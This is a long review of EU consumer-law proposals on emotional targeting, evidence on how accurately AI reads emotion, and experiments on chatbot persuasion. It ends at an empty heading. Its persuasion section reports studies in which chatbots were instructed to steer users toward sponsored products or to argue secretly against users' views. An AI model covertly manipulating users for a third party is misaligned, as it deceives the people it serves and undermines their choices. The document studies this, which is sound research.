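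The Commission has also grouped emotion with other weaknesses. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public consultation, describes concern about advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states". A person short of money may be easier to exploit than a sad person, and it is hard to see why the law should protect only the sad person.

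Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, a brief for the DSA Observatory research project, turn the theory into proposals. They trace manipulative design to a conflict of interest between companies, which want to extract time, attention and money, and users, who want to run their own lives. Under current law, the test is whether a practice distorted a particular decision. They argue that this test misses services whose whole design works against the user, even when nobody can identify a specific bad decision. They would make exploiting digital asymmetry or digital vulnerability a breach of professional diligence, and would ban a list of specific designs outright.

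It would also require the trader to explain a practice and hand over the relevant evidence once there was some sign that the practice was unfair. In the midnight example, a regulator might find that test shoppers who mention a break-up get the mattress offer sooner than those who don't. The retailer would then have to explain the difference, and showing that its records never contained the word "sad" would not be enough. This is an advantage over any rule that requires proof that a system inferred an emotion, and it suggests that a general reform could do more about hidden emotional targeting than a law written specifically against it.

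### How EDRi's position differs

EDRi accepts most of this theory but still refers to emotion explicitly. Its January 2026 position paper, *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), calls for a general duty of "structural fairness" for all digital services. Like the DSA Observatory brief, the paper would make traders justify their designs, and it treats vulnerability as something that design and circumstances can produce in anyone. But it stresses that some groups are more exposed than others and keeps the existing categories of age, disability and economic dependence.

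Its proposals would make addictive design presumptively unfair if it used emotional profiling to draw people into compulsive use. They would also ban prompts that an app sends to bring people back when it infers that they are bored or distressed, and personalisation that exploits distress, fatigue, addiction or financial pressure. The brief by Albert and colleagues contains no comparable provisions on emotion. It proposes a blacklist of manipulative, deceptive and addictive designs, and leaves emotional targeting to that list and the general standard.

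Even so, EDRi's proposed prohibition differs from the rule that Rosenberg's complaint about emotional asymmetry would suggest. It bars companies from exploiting a customer's distress, just as it bars them from exploiting tiredness or debt, whether or not the customer can read feelings in the seller. A chatbot with no simulated warmth would break the rule if it made an offer sooner because a customer was upset.

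The paper also shows how easily such a ban can reach too far. Its summary proposes banning personalisation that "exploits" distress, but a later passage would treat the use of distress signals "to shape content, prices or pathways" as unfair. Read literally, the later wording covers a chatbot that answers a desperate message with a helpline number, because the user's distress shaped the reply. EDRi presumably doesn't want to ban helplines, but a court would have to apply the words legislators chose.

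Critics of the structural theory say that a concept of vulnerability that covers everyone may not help anyone in particular. The lawyer Norbert Reich, whom Helberger and colleagues cite, wanted to keep vulnerability separate from the ordinary weakness of consumers so that the concept would not expand too far. Fineman accepts that vulnerability varies in degree and kind from person to person. An authority with a small staff needs a reason to investigate one service before another, and the claim that every user is vulnerable doesn't provide one. Traders have a similar difficulty with a ban on "hostile and unfair design", because much of what a shop does to attract customers serves its own interests. A presumption of unfairness would also be expensive if companies had to justify every harmless adjustment.

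The structural theory is also compatible with a specific rule on emotion. EU consumer law already combines a general standard with a blacklist. Albert and colleagues want to extend that blacklist, as does EDRi, and emotional targeting could be added to it. The theory makes a rule on emotion hard to defend as the main remedy, but a specific ban can still be worthwhile where a practice is clearly harmful and the general standard is slow to apply.

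### Unreliable readings

All the positions so far assume that the seller's software works, which a sceptic can deny. If its estimates are little better than guesses, the seller has no special knowledge of the buyer, and the emotional asymmetry is mostly a marketing claim. Researchers dispute how well software reads emotion, and people who describe its commercial powers often have a reason to exaggerate. The Facebook document about insecure teenagers, for example, was reportedly part of a pitch to a bank, so it may have overstated what the product could do.

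Public opinion is not much better as evidence. In the Commission's review of consumer law, 37% of consumers had the impression that a company knew about their vulnerabilities and used them commercially. CIPL emphasizes the word "impression" when it quotes this figure. Someone who sees a mattress advertisement after a bad night may conclude that the company read her mood, even though it showed the advertisement to everyone.

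If the sceptic is right, a rule based on the seller's superior knowledge would lend official support to vendors' claims, and might take inspectors away from cruder practices that certainly work. If the offence consisted of exploiting knowledge of a customer's emotions, a company could also defend itself by proving that its software read those emotions inaccurately.

This objection is strongest for systems that rely on faces or bodily signals. It is weaker in the case of the woman who told the chatbot at midnight that her partner had left. A system can infer from her words, without any theory of facial expressions, that she is probably unhappy, although it could still misjudge whether she is grieving or relieved.

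The usual reply is that wrong estimates can hurt people too. A calm customer scored as desperate may see a higher price, and a distressed customer scored as calm may miss a safeguard. Neither can correct a mistake she doesn't know about. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat therefore consider personalisation unfair when it relies on inferred traits "that people cannot verify or contest".

A seller can also profit from software that is wrong about most of the people it flags as distressed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 shoppers are distressed, and that the software classifies 80% of distressed shoppers and 80% of the others correctly. It will flag 40 of the 50 distressed shoppers, but also 190 of the 950 others, so only 40 of the 230 people it flags, or about 17%, are distressed. That is still more than three times the share among all shoppers. The sceptic is right that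 the seller doesn't know how any one of these shoppers feels, but a seller with an offer that works mainly on distressed people would do better to show it to the flagged group than to shoppers in general.

The reply about errors changes the reason for regulating. A company that misjudges a customer acts on false information about her, and the GDPR already requires personal data to be accurate. That harm would remain even if the customer could read the seller perfectly. The reply therefore supports controls on emotion inference in general, or on decisions people can't challenge, but adds little to the claim that the seller's advantage in reading the customer is wrong in itself.

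### The questions in dispute

Four questions divide these positions, and evidence can at least narrow each of them.

1. How accurate are the estimates? The relevant test uses the inputs a seller would have and customers who are behaving naturally. A good result for typed messages would say little about webcams, and a poor result for webcams would say little about typed messages.

2. How much does an emotional estimate add? A seller that personalises its offers may well outperform one that doesn't, but that comparison can't isolate emotion. The useful comparison is between two sellers with the same purchase histories, browsing records and wording, only one of which also estimates mood. A small difference would favour the structural theorists. A large one would give legislators a reason to single emotion out.

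3. Does existing law leave a harmful practice untouched? The best candidate is still the true statement timed for a customer's weakest moment. If current rules on aggressive practices or professional diligence already cover that case, a new rule might make violations easier to prove, but it would not be filling a gap.

4. Could authorities enforce a separate rule without making things worse? They would have to detect emotional targeting in systems that store no emotional label, and stop companies from switching to substitutes such as the hour of the night. They would also need a rule that companies could obey without profiling their customers more closely, and that still allowed a chatbot to recognise a customer in crisis.

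## How accurately AI reads emotion

A vendor might tell the home-goods retailer that its mood detector is 90% accurate. This means that the software's answer matched a reference answer, which researchers call the ground truth, in 90% of cases. Researchers obtain reference answers in very different ways. They may ask an actor to look sad and label the picture "sad", show volunteers a sad film and assume it saddened them, ask observers what a person seems to feel, or ask the person directly. A seller might care most about later behaviour, such as whether a customer the software flagged as distressed returns the mattress.

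These standards can produce different results for the same person at the same moment. The woman shopping for bed linen at midnight might look calm to anyone watching through a webcam but say, if asked, that she felt wretched. Software that labelled her "calm" would be correct by the observer's standard but not by her own.

A person's own report comes closest to what most people mean by her emotion, but it is also imperfect. For *egoEMOTION* (2025), a dataset that combines first-person video with body signals, volunteers described their feelings after each task. *egoEMOTION* acknowledges that memory may have distorted those descriptions, and that a single description can't capture how feelings change during a task.

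### Accuracy, false alarms and base rates

In the invented example of 1,000 shoppers, 50 of whom were distressed, the software was 80% accurate. A program that labeled every shopper calm would be 95% accurate but would detect no distress.

Researchers therefore often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged people who are distressed, and recall is the share of distressed people whom the software flags. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low. The table shows how the same software performs on two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in how common distress is (the base rate).

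| | 50 of 1,000 distressed | 500 of 1,000 distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed people flagged | 40 | 400 |
| Calm people flagged by mistake | 190 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 17% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for distress | 0.29 | 0.80 |

If software wrongly flags one calm person in five as sad, most of its alarms will be false in a group where calm people far outnumber sad ones. The same software can look far better when researchers test it on equal numbers of sad and calm people than it would on an ordinary shopping site.

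Studies that cover several emotions often report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each emotion so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. *EmoS* (2026), a benchmark for following emotions as they unfold, shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. Neutral moments made up 37.1% of its material, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been 37.1% accurate. EmotionLLaMA, a model built for emotion recognition, scored 36.9%. The general-purpose model Qwen-3 reached 58% but was weaker on the rare emotions.

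### Faces

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, trace most emotion datasets to theories of basic emotions like Ekman's, which links each emotion on his list with a typical expression, such as a scowl with anger. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a large review of the evidence for such links. They found no one-to-one match between facial movements and emotions, according to the summary by Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*

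*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites later meta-analyses that pooled results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. When people felt anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise, the predicted expression appeared about 22% of the time. The correlation between the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Software that relied on the typical sad face would miss most sad people. The 22% figure doesn't measure false alarms, where people make a sad face without being sad.

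Defenders of the basic-emotion theory reply that social rules about what to show, people's control of their feelings, and differences in facial muscles interfere with the expression of emotion. This may be enough to defend the theory, but it doesn't help a seller, whose camera records the face after that interference.

There is also good evidence that faces carry some information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. Viewers' reports varied along 21 dimensions of emotion, and their facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. This result is compatible with the meta-analyses, because a statistical model of many small movements can do better across thousands of reactions than the six stereotyped expressions, which are poor guides. But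 the same study found "massive individual differences in experience", and its clips were chosen to provoke emotion, so the result may not apply to someone browsing bed linen online.

General-purpose AI models have had mixed results reading emotion in photographs. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best four models were right just over 60% of the time overall. Some scored above 70% on the easier collections of photographs, but the best scored only about 50% on two harder ones, AffectNet and SFEW 2.0. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored below 25%, mostly because they could not extract enough information from blurry pictures.

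Facial emotion datasets often mix real feeling with performance, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) could identify posed smiles, where the mouth moves without the cheeks rising, but found no consistent method for other emotions. It also counted recognisable film actors as posing. Videos have the same problem if people perform on request. *Chehre* (2026) tested models on 2,111 videos of expressions that people made in response to emoji. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had low accuracy, though the researchers switched off GPT-5.6-Terra's reasoning.

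Some systems score much higher. In *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025), a specialised system reached 92.68% on a dataset of spontaneous expressions from 41 people. It works from 3D video, which an ordinary webcam doesn't supply. In at least one of the tests, the emotion label also came from the task that was meant to produce the emotion. Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) warn in *Take it Personally* that when laboratory data on body signals is labelled this way, a model can learn to recognise the stimulus instead of what the person felt. The same could happen with faces.

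Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence that machines can match people at judging emotions in faces, in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*. They used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of experts reached only 0.20 across all 40 emotions. For example, one expert gave a face the maximum score for relief, while two others saw none. On the five emotions they agreed on most, such as anger and elation, pairs of experts reached 0.47.

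Eleven open models averaged 0.43 on those five emotions when they wrote out their ratings. The researchers then asked one question per emotion, such as whether the face expressed anger, and used the probability that the model assigned to "yes". The average rose to 0.55, and every model agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. A commercial product, Hume Face, matched the experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from chance to 0.43 when the benchmark's prompt no longer required exactly 25 emotions for every face and included worked examples. Some of the poor scores in this field are probably due to poorly designed prompts, and a seller with access to a model's internal probabilities could get more accurate readings than its written answers provide.

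But those portraits didn't show real people, so there was no felt emotion to identify. The models learned to agree with experts about how a face looks. On photographs of real people posing, the better questioning method helped only a little, and not for every model.

*Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, about a tutoring program for students, compares facial software's readings with students' own reports of their emotions. The two agreed 75.6% of the time, once the researchers had grouped similar emotions together. Agreement was 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise. Such a system might satisfy a retailer that wanted to know when customers were pleased, but the retailer could learn very little from the overall figure about how well the system reads any other emotion.

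AI also reads emotion less accurately when the picture is poor, as it might be on a laptop in a dark bedroom. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven recent models on clips with missing or degraded signals, and none reached an F1 of 0.50. When the face was already degraded, removing the sound lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash's F1 from 0.50 to 0.37.

### Voices

Researchers have better natural material for voices than for faces, because people talk at length in podcasts. The standard collection, MSP-Podcast, consists of short clips, each labelled by at least five listeners (*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, 2025). In a 2025 competition using this collection, software had to choose among eight emotions, and the winner, *MEDUSA* (2025), was right 43% of the time. *ABHINAYA* (2025) came fourth with a macro-F1 of 0.42 and reached 0.44 after the deadline,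 compared with 0.33 for the organisers' baseline. Random guessing would be right one time in eight, so these systems clearly detected something, but they were wrong about most clips.

Older studies of emotion recognition from voices are a weak guide to its accuracy. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches* cites a finding that about 81% of papers using IEMOCAP, a popular set of acted conversations, gave results that others could not reproduce, mainly because researchers had split the data into training and test sets differently.

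General-purpose models that accept sound do worse at reading emotion than specialised ones. Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (*Audio System One Model*, 2026) tested six of them on MSP-Podcast without extra training. The best had a macro-F1 of 0.31, against about 0.40 for the best specialised systems. The probabilities that all six gave for each emotion were also further from the listeners' votes than the emotion's overall frequency would have been.

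The researchers also checked whether the best of the six models detected emotion from the speaker's voice or from the words. Given only a written transcript, it kept 84% of its score. On 17 other collections of recordings, where the words gave no clue to the emotion, the best general model fell to 0.28, while the researchers' own system scored 0.42. These were fairly small models, and larger ones may be better at detecting emotion from the voice. But if they behave the same way, a retailer that moved its chatbot from text to speech would gain little insight into customers' moods.

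All these scores measure agreement with listeners. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether models trained on listeners' labels could predict what speakers said they felt. The study used 273 unscripted monologues, and the speaker rated her own arousal and valence after each one. It measured agreement by concordance correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

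For arousal, the voice model's agreement was 0.48 with observers' ratings and 0.03 with the speakers' own ratings. For valence, most models' agreement with the speakers was about 0.3. Human observers did no better. Their arousal ratings had no relation to the speakers' own, and their agreement with the speakers on valence was also about 0.3. The software was therefore not the only source of error, and a model that learns from observers probably reproduces their errors.

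The results were much better when the speaker was talking about something that mattered to her. Agreement on valence, or how good or bad she felt, was 0.8 for the most personally significant monologues, 0.49 for the next group, and near zero for the least significant. By this measure, it is much easier to tell how good or bad a customer feels when she says that her partner has just left than when she is comparing thread counts. One weakness of the 0.8 figure is that the same language model, gpt-oss-20B, both decided which monologues were significant and made the predictions that scored best on them. The researchers checked a tenth of its significance ratings by hand, and only for obvious errors.

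### Wearables

A company that sells smartwatches can measure its customers' pulses, which a home-goods website normally can't. Kunc and colleagues tested how well a watch can detect emotion in daily life. Over four weeks, an app asked people at various moments whether they had just felt an intense emotion. The researchers trained a neural network on more than two million ten-second stretches of pulse data from 22 people, then tested it on 24 others, who had given 3,066 usable answers.

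The software recognised emotion no better than naive baselines in people whose data it had not been trained on. The same network was almost five times as good as the baselines at recognising physical activity, so the pulse data did contain usable information. Training on the wearer's own earlier answers improved emotion recognition, and mattered more than training on other people's data. A shop would therefore learn little from a new customer's pulse, while a watch company that regularly asked its users how they felt could slowly collect enough answers to make its readings useful. The test was easier than real life in one respect, since nearly half the answers reported an intense emotion, partly because the app tended to ask when another program had already detected signs of one.

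Commercial stress scores have a similar weakness. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of research on students, describes two studies of Garmin watches. In one, the stress score was linked to moderately and strongly positive moods but not to agitated, unhappy ones, contrary to what its name suggests. In the other, the score barely predicted the stress people reported, and heart rate alone predicted it better. *Can heart rate variability data from the Apple Watch electrocardiogram quantify stress?* found real but weak correlations between heart signals and the stress wearers perceived.

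*FEEL* (2026) reports much better results from body signals, though much of the difference may come from the labels used as ground truth. Models trained on self-reports reached F1 scores of up to 0.87 when tested against experts' labels, but predicted other people's self-reports poorly. *FEEL* attributes this to the subjectivity of self-reports. The 0.87 is also the best result from many combinations, so a firm shouldn't expect it from any given device.

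### Cultures and groups

An average score can hide large differences between people. In the study of 45,231 facial reactions, people in Japan and in Western countries used many of the same facial movements for similar experiences, but with different intensity. Software trained on American faces to judge happiness by the size of a smile would misjudge how happy Japanese customers were, even if it recognised their smiles correctly. Cultural variation is one reason the EU AI Act gives for doubting that emotion recognition systems are reliable.

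Ifländer and colleagues worry more about software that consistently attributes certain emotions to certain social groups. If a system often reads members of one group as angry, they may be treated worse and may start to censor what they express. These errors are worse than random ones because they fall on the same people each time and don't cancel out. A retailer with an overall false-alarm rate of 20% could have a rate of 10% for four-fifths of its customers and 60% for the rest.

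Emotion categories can cause errors for everyone. Ifländer and colleagues point out that a system that uses a short list of basic emotions may label frustration as anger, and that the label doesn't show what the emotion is about. A customer annoyed by a slow checkout and one furious with her former partner could get the same label, though a seller would want to treat them differently.

Small or unusual samples make it hard to know how accurately these systems read other people. The 24 people in the smartwatch test had an average age of about 26, and *egoEMOTION* warns that its sample may not represent more diverse populations. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested their voice system more broadly, on 21 unfamiliar collections in 13 languages. It averaged a macro-F1 of 0.43, but that average doesn't show how well the system would work for a retailer's customers in any one country.

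### Text and emotional-intelligence tests

Language models have done best on written tests. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of the tests. The 467 people who took both versions found them about equally difficult overall.

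Three of the five tests involve choosing the best way to handle an emotional situation, and the other two involve identifying what a fictional person feels. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. On these two tests, the models scored 78% and 85%, against 60% and 67% for people. The 18-point lead on each was smaller than the models' lead on any of the other three tests.

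Picking "relief" for Alfonso differs from reading a customer's emotions. The test item supplies the relevant facts and five possible answers, and a psychological theory of how people evaluate events determines which answer is correct. Alfonso is fictional, so he has no feelings that could prove the theory wrong. A real employee in his position might have liked the supervisor or might dread the replacement. Customers leave out most of their story, may joke about something that hurts, and don't provide a list of possible answers. The tests measure knowledge of what people typically feel, which is less useful when someone's feelings are atypical, as they would be if the woman at midnight has wanted her partner gone for a year.

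*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that large language models also beat people, including psychology students, on standard tests of cognitive empathy, which means understanding what others think and feel. The models scored well below people on affective empathy, which means sharing those feelings, but exploiting a customer requires only cognitive empathy.

A chatbot can also sound perceptive without being so. *HEART* (2026) compared people and models in conversations about emotional support. The leading models agreed with human judges about 79% of the time on which replies showed more empathy. The study concluded that models imitate the form of empathy better than its function, relying on warmth and fluency where people draw more on context. A customer who feels understood by a shopping assistant may therefore overestimate its insight.

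### Disagreement and false confidence

People often disagree about the emotion in a text, and a good reader knows when a message is ambiguous. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five people. All of a comment's labelers chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments. The researchers had four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label 2,000 comments 40 times each, and compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the human labels.

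The language models' answers differed from people's by 0.45 to 0.59 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A much smaller model trained on the same collection differed by 0.30. The sample was chosen to include many disputed comments, which might have made the task harder. But even where all the human labellers agreed, the gap was 0.31 to 0.56 for the language models and 0.10 for the trained one. The language models' answers also varied only slightly more on comments that people disagreed about, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24, so a model may give the same answer repeatedly for a message that readers would interpret differently.

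The models did well on emotions that have their own vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, but badly on approval and realisation, which depend more on context. Three of the four also overcounted disapproval and annoyance and undercounted neutral comments. On a shopping site, that bias would make ordinary customers look irritated. The comparison is rough because, as the researchers concede, asking one model 40 times is not the same as asking 40 people.

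Inoshita's June 2026 paper argues that some of this uncertainty will remain however good the models become. It defines a message's emotional meaning as the share of a population of readers who would choose each possible label. More labellers can make estimates of those shares more precise, but they can't remove the disagreement among readers. With only a few labellers and many possible labels, researchers can't reliably estimate how much readers disagree about any one message. A model's high confidence is therefore no evidence that it has identified the message's meaning.

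Suppose one reader in ten would detect relief in the midnight customer's message. If five people label it, the chance that none of them picks relief is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The dataset will therefore probably omit a reading that a tenth of the population would share.

Inoshita adds a moral premise, that a system should not have the final word on something it can't recover, and concludes that people should have the final say about their own emotions. The statistical part of the argument is convincing, but it concerns what readers would say a writer feels, which may differ from what the writer does feel. It would apply less directly to a company that asked customers how they felt and trained its software on the answers. Inoshita also accepts that these systems can detect real differences between groups of people, which may be all a seller needs.

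### Strangers, friends and the person's own report

Schlegel and colleagues write that automatic emotion recognition has reached human-level accuracy, even on natural material. That is roughly right for text if the humans are strangers to the writer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. The writers marked the emotions they had expressed, choosing from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, identified these emotions with an F1 of 0.40. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and those who differed in at least two of these scored 0.28.

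The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked. Their precision was 0.38, the same as the similar strangers', so about six in ten of the emotions the models named were ones the author had not marked. Similar strangers also matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. The sadness result matters for the midnight case, where the seller would want to detect sadness.

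*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) reports a larger test, using 7,200 posts that combined words and pictures. The people who wrote the posts labelled them with six emotions, and three readers tried to recover the labels for 1,440 of them. The models were about as accurate as the readers. The readers' majority vote had an F1 of 0.48, a model trained on the remaining posts scored 0.51, and a general-purpose model without that training scored 0.49. Sadness was one of the easier emotions for both readers and models, at just over 0.60. Both did better when they correctly understood the event behind the post, which is the kind of information the woman gave when she explained why she needed new sheets.

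The readers agreed with each other more than with the writers. For joy, two readers typically agreed at 0.82, but the readers' majority vote matched the writer's own label at only 0.58. Software could therefore copy the readers' consensus perfectly and still misread many of the people who wrote the posts. In both studies, the writers labelled the emotion they had expressed, not necessarily what they felt, so an unhappy person who wrote a cheerful post would count as cheerful.

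Friends are a harder standard than strangers, and neither study tested them. Strangers who resembled the writer did slightly better than other strangers, which suggests that knowing someone helps, and a friend knows far more than a person's age, gender and race. A friend knows how the writer sounds when upset and what happened last week. But a companion app with months of conversations on file might have some of this information too, and in the smartwatch study the wearer's own earlier data helped most. A useful study would have a close friend and such an app read the same messages and check both readings against the writer's own report, but none of the studies described here did this.

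A study that uses people's own reports of their emotions as ground truth can't show that software is more accurate than those reports, because any disagreement counts as the software's error. To show that a system knows how a customer feels better than she does, researchers would need a standard independent of both. They could ask shoppers how they feel, record the software's estimate at the same moment, and test which better predicts who later regrets or returns the purchase. None of the accuracy studies cited here did this.

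The studies also didn't test customers talking to a shop, the situation that matters most to consumer law. They used podcasts, portraits, social media posts and laboratory tasks, so they don't show how common distress is among shoppers or how many false alarms a seller would get. Many of the tests used small, cheap or older models and may underestimate the strongest current ones, although a retailer paying for thousands of conversations may well choose a cheap model too. The case for a separate rule often compares a chatbot with a human salesperson, but none of these studies tested a chatbot and an experienced salesperson on the same customer.

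## Whether knowing a person's emotional state helps to sell or persuade

A seller gains from accurately reading a customer's mood only if the reading changes what the customer buys. To find out whether emotional asymmetry matters commercially, researchers therefore have to measure what people choose, give or come to believe, not just how accurately their emotions are read.

Many experiments test whether AI has an advantage in persuading people, but they don't all measure the same advantage. An AI may persuade people well while knowing nothing about them. It may do better with personal data, such as their age or politics, and better still if it knows how they feel at that moment. Only a gain from knowing people's current emotional state would support a rule aimed at emotional asymmetry, since a seller can have the other advantages without estimating anyone's mood.

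### Persuasion without reading the customer

The shopping experiment closest to the midnight example involved no emotion estimates. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. Without telling them, the researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, and 22.4% of them chose one, about what chance would produce. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one, which was not a significant increase. When the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

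People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Tailoring the pitch to the reader was also linked to success, but less strongly. The study left the choice of tactics to the models, so it can't show that any one tactic caused the result. With an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label, the share of people who picked a sponsored book was still 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

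The chatbots didn't make people want a book more. In each group, between 30% and 39% of people kept the book they had chosen when offered a dollar instead, and the groups didn't differ significantly. On this evidence, a chatbot is much better at changing which product someone chooses than at making them want to buy. The home-goods chatbot might move the woman from cheap sheets to expensive ones more easily than it could sell her a mattress she hadn't come for. But the participants weren't spending their own money, and most people choose a mattress more carefully than a novel.

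AI also persuades people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, people discussed a British policy question and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. AI moved their ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 4.6 points further than elite debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth, the persuaders asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

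AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. None of this requires sensing anyone's mood. However, the experiments didn't include experienced salespeople, who may rely more on reading the customer.

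Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, the researchers found no lasting effect on donations. This fading may matter little to a seller, who needs customers to stay persuaded only until they have paid and can no longer return the goods.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own chances to persuade people. They gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the assistants had secret instructions to argue against their users' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.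 This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had an ordinary assistant and then one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the question.

The stealthy assistants had few chances to argue, since after five weeks only a third of the people assigned to them had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested money topics on the home page, but 40% still never encountered the argument. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would have been only about 0.06 standard deviations in that group.

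A shopping assistant has an easier task, because its customers arrive wanting to talk about products. The result applies better to a general assistant or companion app whose owner wants it to slip a product into conversation. A user who mentions a break-up may give such a system an opening to do so, but Velez and colleagues did not test emotional openings.

### What personal data adds

People often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that personal data helps to persuade. In the experiment, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, some against another person and some against GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of a participant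 agreeing more with the other side by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent without it.

That figure combines two advantages, because it compares an AI that has personal data with a person who doesn't. Isolating the value of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference in that comparison too, but it contained a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, now estimate a gain of 48.7% in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9% to a gain of 127.6%, so personal data may have helped GPT-4 a lot or not at all.

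*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, which found a small benefit from personalisation. In them, 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 models. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. They put a person's opinion, and her explanation of it, into the model's instructions; they trained models on conversations together with personal data; and they used a second model to pick the reply that looked most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

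The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only about 150 people debated GPT-4 with personal data and about 150 without, too few to measure a modest difference. The outcomes also differ, and a percentage change in odds on a five-point scale can't be compared directly with points on a 100-point scale.

The conversations also differed. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at each stage, whereas some of the later models made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation. If people are persuaded mostly by facts, tailoring may add more when there is little room for facts. The debaters also argued for a side the researchers had assigned at random, so their messages revealed little about them. People in the larger experiments discussed their own opinions, so even a model without a profile could learn something useful from the conversation. A shop's chatbot can do the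 same, and it would probably learn more from the woman's two sentences about her evening than from her age and education.

A message tailored to the wrong person can work less well than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals written by language models and by people. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the two studies, while appeals personalised for someone else consistently did worse than generic ones. Tailoring a message to an estimate of mood is probably riskier than tailoring it to a recorded age, because the estimate can be wrong, or right but out of date an hour later.

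Reviews of the research don't settle whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation. In any case, age, education and party don't change from day to day, so a seller might use them to decide which customer to approach, but not when.

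### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

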